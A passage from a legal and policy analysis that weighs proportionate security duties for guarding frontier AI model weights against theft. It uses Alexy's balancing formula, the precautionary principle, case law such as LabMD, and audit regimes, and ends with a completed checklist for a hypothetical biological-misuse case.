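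This example also shows a limit of the method. Alexy inferred the grade "moderate" from the outcome rather than finding it in the judgment, because a serious interference would have made the ban unconstitutional. Someone who thinks criminal punishment is always a serious interference could use the same formula to conclude that the judges were wrong.

### Grading Case A

For Case A, the harm of a biological attack is serious. The SL3 burden of $60 million a year and closer checks on staff is moderate for a company that trains frontier models, and it is certain. The SL4 burden is arguably serious because it would slow the research itself. With equal abstract weights, the formula gives these results:

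| Duty | Evidence of the danger | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | Plausible | (4 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) | 1, a tie |
| SL3 | Certain | (4 × 1) / (2 × 1) | 2, justified |
| SL3 | Not evidently false | (4 × 1/4) / (2 × 1) | 1/2, unjustified |
| SL4 | Plausible | (4 × 1/2) / (4 × 1) | 1/2, unjustified |
| SL4 | Certain | (4 × 1) / (4 × 1) | 1, a tie |

When the evidence is plausible, a legislator may therefore require SL3 but does not have to. Better evidence would clearly justify the requirement, but the regulator would need it for three claims: that the model helps novices, that a group without state backing would try to steal it, and that SL3 would usually stop such a group. An uplift study can strengthen only the first. Since the argument is no more reliable than its weakest part, a grade of 1/2 is realistic and a grade of 1 is probably out of reach.

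The abstract weights can break the tie. Alexy says that the right to life weighs more in the abstract than a general freedom to act. If life counts as 4 and the freedom to conduct a business as 2, SL3's result rises from 1, a tie, to 2, and SL4's rises from 1/2 to a tie. The company would reply that SL4 also restricts its scientists' freedom of research, which deserves more weight than business freedom. The formula does not determine whether the company is right about that.

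The grades are also too coarse to reflect some large differences. When protection averts only a quarter of the harm, the price at which the SL3-type package pays for itself rises from $750 million to $3 billion. But a quarter of an epidemic is still a serious harm, so its grade stays at 4.

Alexy describes a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256, each double the one before. If the harm is in the top grade, the SL3 burden in the middle one (16) and the SL4 burden in the lowest of the three serious grades (64), plausible evidence gives a result of 8 for SL3 and 2 for SL4. Both duties now pass on the same facts, because the finer scale can grade a catastrophe above a serious burden. He defends the doubling by arguing that interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it grows. That is reasonable for rights, but the doubling also magnifies any very serious danger a government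 can name.

*Una vez más*, a Spanish critique of the formula, raises the related objection that the laws of balancing only limit a decision-maker's discretion and do not determine which outcome to prefer, so the arithmetic misrepresents them. That is a good reason to use the formula as a checklist. If a regulator has to write down six grades and a reason for each, a court can examine them, and the final number adds little.

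### Gross disproportion and the AI Act

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) applied Alexy's formula to the draft AI Act. Like Ebers, they objected that the Act classifies whole areas of use in advance. They would build scenarios from four elements borrowed from climate research: the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what responses are already in place. They would then use a proportionality test to check whether the Act's risk category fits.

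Novelli and colleagues test whether a risk category is proportionate by dividing its burden by the importance of the interest at risk. They score the burden by how much the category interferes with a system's purpose: 16 for unacceptable risk, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal. They score the interest on a similar scale, from 1 (light) to 16 (major), and include abstract weights in both the numerator and the denominator. A result below 1 means the category is too soft, and a result above 4 means it is too strict.

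Their upper limit of 4 comes from the British safety rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would take a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the added safety. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act's duties for high-risk systems in the same way. If a cost is grossly disproportionate once it reaches three times the benefit, the loss needed to justify the SL3-type package in Case A falls from $3 billion to $1 billion, and the loss needed for the SL4-type package falls from $176 billion to about $59 billion.

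The method is useful because it identifies rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* similarly describes the aim as avoiding obvious disproportion in either direction, in its discussion of the European Parliament's amendments. However, Novelli and colleagues leave out reliability to keep the presentation simple. In Case A, a moderate burden (2) divided by a severe danger (4) gives 1/2, so SL3 would be too soft, while SL4 would be in range at 1. With a reliability of 1/2 for the danger, SL3 scores 1 and SL4 scores 2, so both are in range. Leaving out reliability therefore pushes the regulator towards the stricter duty, and doubt about the evidence is the main difficulty for AI security.

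According to Mougan and colleagues, a measure fails the balancing test in EU law only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. They would also discount constraints the company created itself. For example, if the company in Case A keeps copies of its weights at ten sites for convenience, it should not be able to cite the cost of guarding all ten.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle is another way to handle weak evidence. According to Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, it was originally meant to justify political action against severe or irreversible environmental harm when scientific uncertainty rules out a full risk or cost-benefit analysis. EU law has since extended it to public health and consumer safety. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted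 definition of the principle and no agreement on how to decide when it applies.

The precautionary principle was made for cases like the theft of model weights, where the loss of control is permanent, the possible harm is catastrophic, and nobody can wait for a series of thefts to estimate the odds. Alexy's epistemic law of balancing weighs against precaution, because the heavier an interference with a right, the more certain its premises must be.

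Critics object that precaution can justify almost any control, because nobody can prove a model harmless and an official can always say that the risk is uncertain and the harm might be great. Majone (2002) warned that the precautionary principle expands regulators' discretion, which they can use for protectionism as well as legitimate concerns. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that a strong version of the principle contradicts itself, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. For example, locking down Case A's model could delay a vaccine or a security fix that researchers would have found with it, and precaution against that loss would mean leaving the model alone.

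EU courts have answered part of this objection by requiring evidence. In the leading rulings, *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* (2002), the judges upheld a ban on feeding certain antibiotics to farm animals to make them grow faster. The Council had adopted the ban for fear that bacteria would become resistant. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law, explains that the judges did not demand conclusive proof of the danger but did rule out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The article also notes that a regulator must first assess how likely and how serious the harm is.

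In Case A, test results showing that the model helps novices would satisfy this requirement, but a minister's speculation that some future model might help them would not.

Precaution still requires balancing. The European Commission (2000) said in its guidelines that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with earlier measures and based on the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. A regulator acting on precaution can therefore rely on a rough estimate, but cannot ignore the $440 million a year difference between the SL4-type and SL3-type packages.

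The EU code uses the precautionary principle even more narrowly. In one recital, Samwald and colleagues recognise that the principle is important for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. They therefore say that developers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. Precaution thus widens the list of dangers that a company must examine, while another recital requires the response to be proportionate. This is sensible because looking for a danger costs much less than defending against it.

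Precaution can also be a reason to gather more evidence. Mougan and colleagues reconcile it with proportionality by giving considerable weight to continued testing until the results inspire enough confidence. A further uplift study would cost a few million dollars, far less than the SL4-type package, and could show whether the package is worth considering.

A regulator acting on precaution may ask the producer to prove that a product is safe, but *The precautionary principle*, an official summary on EUR-Lex, says this must be decided case by case and cannot become a general rule. It would be fair to ask the company in Case A to show that its model adds no danger, since the company has the model and the first tests were worrying, but unfair to ask the same of every university. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) also treats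 the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion and examines how far challengers can use it against measures that protect too little. A patients' group or another government could try the same argument if the EU let companies guard dangerous weights with little more than passwords.

### Security and scientific freedom on one scale

Some critics think this kind of weighing is confused because security and scientific freedom have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared it to judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. The constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that the language of weights makes moral choices look more precise than they are and hides the arguments that should decide them. The legal scholar Grégoire Webber has argued that when two goods share no measure, a judge who claims to have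 weighed them has only chosen between them. The choice may be legitimate, but Webber wants legislatures to make it openly.

The objection applies to security mandates because fewer expected deaths and fewer published papers are different things. The $200 million for slowed research in the Case A table covers lost output but not a scientist's freedom to choose what to study. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports another complaint, that balancing deprives rights of the legal force they should have.

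Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, not the things themselves. The constitution provides a common point of view, and a rough scale is enough to express the result. He argues that anyone who denies that this is possible must also deny that people can argue rationally about what a constitution requires. The reply is only partly convincing. A shared constitution makes the argument possible, but two careful judges can still grade the same interference differently, and the text rarely settles which of them is right. Alexy claims only that rational grading is possible in at least some cases. *On Apples and Oranges* also distinguishes a moderate position on balancing from radical scepticism and radical optimism.

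Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gives a more practical reply. He uses social importance as the common scale, and the judge weighs only the marginal difference that a measure makes. Barak applied this idea in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about a West Bank security barrier that cut villagers off from their farmland. The court accepted the army commander's view that the chosen route was safer than an alternative. It then compared the small gain in security with the large added harm to the villagers, and struck down most of the disputed route.

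Barak's approach makes Case A much easier to judge. The regulator has to decide whether lowering the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1% is worth slowing this company's research with integrity tests and supervised access for its staff, not whether security is worth more than science. People who disagree about the value of science in general may still agree on this narrower question.

The critics are right that the final choice is moral and political, but refusing to balance does not avoid it. When a court in Jena declined in 1929 to weigh a trespasser's life against a hunter's property, it still decided which took priority.

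### The balance in Cases A and B

In Case A, the balance also supports requiring SL3. Most of the reduction in risk comes from this step, the burden is moderate, and the company would probably pay for much of it to protect its own business. The argument is weakest on the loss from a theft, which must average more than $3 billion on the assumed figures. If an attack with the model would kill 100,000 people, three such attacks for every 1,000 thefts would be enough to reach that average. A legislator can reasonably believe those odds after a worrying uplift study.

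Justifying SL4 would require about 176 such attacks for every 1,000 thefts, a rate that is hard to defend because the thieves would also have to produce and release the pathogen. If the model could help cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people, fewer than two attacks per 1,000 thefts would be enough. A regulator who wants SL4 should therefore present evidence about the size of the worst outbreak the model makes possible, because further arguments about the chance of theft would change the result much less.

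Under every method, the restriction in Case B is disproportionate. Keeping the 40 foreign doctoral students away from the university consortium's weights averts no loss, so any burden it imposes is unjustified. Alexy's scale has no zero, so the danger must be rated at least light (1), but with the lowest reliability (1/4) and weighed against a serious and certain interference with the students' research (4), it gives a ratio of 1/16. The precautionary principle does not support the government either, because it applies only where the danger is uncertain, and the danger from this model is known to be negligible.

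## Writing the rule so that it can be reviewed and changed

The balance for Case A, the closed model that gives novices material help towards a biological weapon, can change within months. Suppose the company starts paying $60 million a year for the SL3-type package, and an equally helpful open-weight model appears 93 days later. If the regulator first reviews the duty after a year, the company will have spent about $45 million protecting a capability that was already publicly available.

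The facts can also change in favour of a stricter duty. If AI tools let a criminal group attack as effectively as a state agency does now, SL3 protection will stop fewer thieves. Security may also become cheaper. If the step up to SL4 cost $50 million a year instead of $440 million, the loss per theft needed to justify it would fall from $44 billion to $5 billion.

Courts have sometimes told legislators to keep up with such changes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, that new developments may oblige the legislature to reconsider an earlier decision. In its cannabis ruling of 1994, it told the legislature to keep monitoring the effects of the ban. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about slaughtering cattle to control mad cow disease, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU institutions have to bring about a change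 in the rules if new evidence shows that milder measures can contain a risk. But someone has to notice that circumstances have changed and sue, so it is better for the rule itself to provide for its revision.

### The order against LabMD

A regulator could require "reasonable security", which never goes out of date, but this approach failed in the case of LabMD, an American laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Against company policy, someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, the firm arranged for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to receive the file.

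In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD, Inc. versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) wrote for a federal appeals court that this order was unenforceable. If the FTC complained that LabMD lacked some measure, x, LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert would disagree. A judge could not use the order to decide which expert was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could ask for y and then z, until the court was managing the business. Violations could cost up to $41,484 each, or per day, and US courts may not punish people for disobeying an order too vague to understand.

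The court did not reject a security duty. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unlawful, and suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs. The ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Under EU data protection law, the company would lose if there were the same tie between experts, at least in claims for damages, because the controller bears the burden of proof.

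The FTC has since written more specific orders. Alston & Bird's *FTC Blog Post Highlights Efforts to Strengthen Data Security Orders* (2020) reviews seven, with requirements such as staff training, access controls, software patching and encryption. The law firm thinks the ruling probably influenced the change, and according to *New and improved*, a law journal commentary, the FTC acknowledged that it had the case in mind.

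### Pipelines and the cost of detail

American pipeline regulation shows how quickly a detailed list of security measures can become a poor fit. In May 2021 hackers broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which then stopped delivering fuel to much of the US East Coast for six days. That July the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, issued a directive requiring specific security measures. According to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022), operators submitted more than 380 requests to use other measures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022) reports complaints that the directive was too prescriptive, allowed too little for differences between facilities and set tight deadlines. A year later, TSA (2022) extended the requirements for another year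 but rewrote them to focus on results.

Detail in a public rule can also help attackers. Suppose the rule required every developer to raise an alarm when more than 10 gigabytes of data left the network in a day. A thief could copy 9 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in about 111 days without setting off the alarm. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a good defence should work even if the attacker knows how it is built. This applies less well to alarms than to encryption, where only the key has to stay secret, because alarms partly depend on the thief not knowing what triggers them. The rule should therefore require an alarm and leave the threshold to a confidential document.

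TSA's later approach suggests how to do this. Operators that TSA designates as critical write their own cybersecurity plans, and once TSA approves a plan, the operator must carry out every measure in it. Under a similar system for AI, a public rule could specify the attacker that a developer must stop, and the approved plan would list the measures in enough detail to satisfy the LabMD judges. An inspector would only have to compare the plan with what the company does. Reviewing plans takes skilled staff, but the work is manageable if the duty covers only the 5 to 15 companies the EU code was expected to cover.

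### Clauses that let a duty change

The rule should state a narrow aim so that a reviewer can tell when the reason for the duty no longer applies. If the aim is only "national security", officials can always find another reason to keep the duty.

When the regulator adopts the duty, it should record the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* partly because it defended its order with reasons it had not given Parliament. US courts also normally judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A useful record would also include what would change the regulator's mind. For example, a regulator might reject SL2 for Case A because it does not protect against an employee who sells a copy of the weights, but agree to reconsider if the company finds a way to run the model without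 giving any employee access to them.

A review date obliges the regulator to look at the duty again, while an expiry date ends the duty unless someone renews it. Expiry puts more pressure on the regulator, but protection can lapse. According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the American non-profit Protect Democracy, legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A similar gap in a duty to protect weights could be harmful. Renewal can also become routine. TSA has repeatedly renewed its pipeline directives, although it used several renewals to amend them. Expiry therefore suits an order against one company, as shown by the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which had no end date. A general rule should stay in force while the regulator reviews it, and developers should have the right to ask a court to order a review if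 the regulator misses one.

Triggers change a duty between reviews. They tend only to tighten it, because the public blames officials for a theft but rarely for research that the duty prevented. A trigger that loosens a duty should therefore take effect automatically, like the EU code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one. For instance, the duty could end 30 days after independent testers find that the exemption applies, unless the regulator gives written reasons for keeping it. A trigger that tightens a duty needs a longer lead time, since a company cannot build an isolated network in a month.

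A security duty defined by the attacker's budget also becomes stricter as attacks get cheaper, without anyone deciding that it should. The rule should therefore specify the attacker's abilities as of a certain date, and the regulator should update that specification publicly and weigh the extra cost each time.

A variation lets one developer depart from the rule, much as the EU code accepts equivalent measures. The applicant should have to show that its alternative protects equally well, and the regulator should have to answer by a deadline. Researchers and universities that bear the burden of the rule should be able to apply too. Reviewing applications takes staff time. At two working days each, the 380 pipeline requests would have occupied three or four people for a year. If many applicants want the same change, the regulator should amend the rule instead. Publishing a short summary of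 each decision would let competitors ask for the same treatment.

### The unpublished framework for pre-release access

Nobody can test a rule without knowing what is in it. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which the government designates a model a "covered frontier model". It also created an unclassified, voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which the government helps to select.

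Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. People who attended briefings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. They also said that the government would keep the models in high-security environments during the review and log who had access to them.

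Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority;
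- 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners for pre-release access.

The government's letter cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework. In August a White House official had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds are valid.

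The government's best argument is that the framework is voluntary. The executive order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, so arguably there is no duty for anyone to challenge. Publishing a list of trusted partners would also show hackers where to look for unreleased models. But a company that has seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse, and a security firm that is not on the list loses early access without knowing why.

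### What has to be public

To apply the four questions, an outsider needs to know the rule's aim and legal basis, which models and people it covers, what kind of attacker it is meant to stop, and why the regulator rejected milder measures. Companies also need to know how to seek a variation. Publishing this information would not help a thief much. The regulator can reasonably keep alarm settings, building plans and intelligence sources secret. It can also withhold test questions, because developers could train on them and some of the answers would help someone build weapons.

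The Daily Signal (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who makes much the same distinction. He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy also did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. By this standard, the government should publish most of the framework and the criteria for choosing partners but could withhold the partners' names.

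A secret threshold is harder to defend because a developer cannot plan for a duty without knowing when it starts. The rule could use a public threshold, such as an amount of training compute, to determine who must take the secret test. Each developer would then receive its own result with reasons.

Published test results also matter because outsiders use them to judge how much danger a protected model adds. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If CAISI stopped, universities and smaller companies would find it harder to show that a model like the one in Case B adds no danger.

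### Letting judges and cleared experts see the rest

Courts already have ways to examine secret evidence. In Britain, a judge can hear it without the affected party while a security-cleared lawyer (a special advocate) argues on that party's behalf. After seeing the evidence, the advocate normally may not discuss it with the party. In 2009 the House of Lords therefore required the government to tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the case against them to instruct their advocates. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court held a closed session to read a lower court's secret judgment, and later said that nothing in that judgment could have affected the outcome.

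In *Kadi* (2013), a case about a man whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism, the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must give the person at least a summary of the reasons and that judges can ask to see the evidence. If the authorities refuse to show it, the judges decide on the evidence they have. American judges can read withheld documents privately in freedom of information cases. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company forced to give up wind farms near a US Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

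These procedures are a poor substitute for an open hearing, because the person who knows the most about a system often cannot comment on the evidence. That matters more in AI than in most security cases, since a lawyer with a clearance cannot easily tell whether a test measures danger or just how well someone wrote the prompts. A court could appoint two or three cleared scientists to repeat the secret test. They would give the judge a confidential report and publicly state whether the result supports the regulator's decision. These scientists may be hard to find, because many people with the right skills work for the laboratories or the government.

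### Checking whether companies comply

Outside auditors, reports to a regulator and companies' own controls are the main ways of checking compliance at present.

| | Illinois law | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | The EU's AI Office, starting from the developer's reports | An auditor the company hires |
| Against what standard | Mainly the developer's own framework | The developer's Security Goal and the code | Not specified in the published dates |
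| When | Every year from 2028 | On release, then at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary, where the risks require one | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Binding? | Yes | Developers choose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way | No |

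Under the act of the Illinois General Assembly, an auditor and a large developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which limits the risk that the audit causes a leak. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, and describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state also gets a redacted version, which is a serious weakness because developers are most likely to redact the most important findings about weight security.

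Officials in the EU can see more, because developers that follow the code send them unredacted frameworks. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand further documents, test models itself and seek fines. However, developers write the reports on their own models, and a report may describe an insider threat programme that the developer does not run properly.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical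 controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines are useful because they come a year before Illinois's first audits, but missing one is not illegal.

Illinois also allows developers to comply by meeting an equivalent federal law or guidance document, which must cover incident reporting and independent audits. None of the Accord's published deadlines concerns incident reporting, so the Accord would probably not qualify.

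The FTC's orders after LabMD show how to make auditors more reliable. Outside assessors must identify the evidence for each conclusion, companies cannot use certain legal privileges to keep the assessors' documents from the FTC, and the FTC can reconsider its approval of an assessor every two years. Senior officers must certify compliance every year. A duty to protect dangerous weights should have similar terms and require an unredacted audit report for the regulator and a public summary. The auditor should also check whether the defences would stop the attacker named in the rule, because a company can comply fully with a security plan that is too weak.

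### A checklist, completed for Case A

The entries use the costs and risks assumed in the earlier steps, and the deadlines are also illustrative. A regulator that cannot fill in a row needs to gather more evidence before adopting the duty or explain in writing why it is acting without that evidence.

| Question | Entry for Case A |
| --- | --- |
| What does the duty protect? | The weights of one closed model, including unfinished versions |
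| Aim | To reduce the chance that a criminal or terrorist group without state backing copies the weights, removes the refusals and makes a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
| Legal basis | Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act; elsewhere, a statute that allows a minimum security level |
| Evidence | Tests show material help for novices (plausible, not certain). An uplift study against the best downloadable model is due in six months |
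| How long will protection matter? | About six months, with a range of three to ten. Nobody has measured the gap for biological weapons |
| Duty | SL3, against attackers as capable as in December 2026. Gather all copies within 30 days, cut access within 60, add controls on copying and insiders within four months. Equivalent measures allowed |
| Alternatives rejected | Publishing a framework: sets no minimum. SL2: misses an employee who sells a copy. SL4: $440 million more a year for one percentage point less risk |
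| Burden | $60 million a year, or about $20 million after the company's own savings; closer checks on staff |
| Research access | Vetted outside teams use the version without refusals through the company's servers. No nationality rule |
| Kept confidential | Alarm settings, site plans, test questions, dangerous answers |
| Compliance | Approved plan; yearly audit by an approved auditor; full report to the regulator, summary to the public |
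| Variation | The company or an affected research institute may apply; answer within 20 working days |
| What lowers the duty? | A downloadable model gives novices equal help. SL3 ends after 30 days unless the regulator gives written reasons; duties against tampering stay |
| What raises it? | Evidence that state hackers pass stolen weights to criminals, or a version that can replace scarce experts. The regulator then considers SL4 |
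| Review and expiry | Review every six months; expires after two years unless renewed with reasons |
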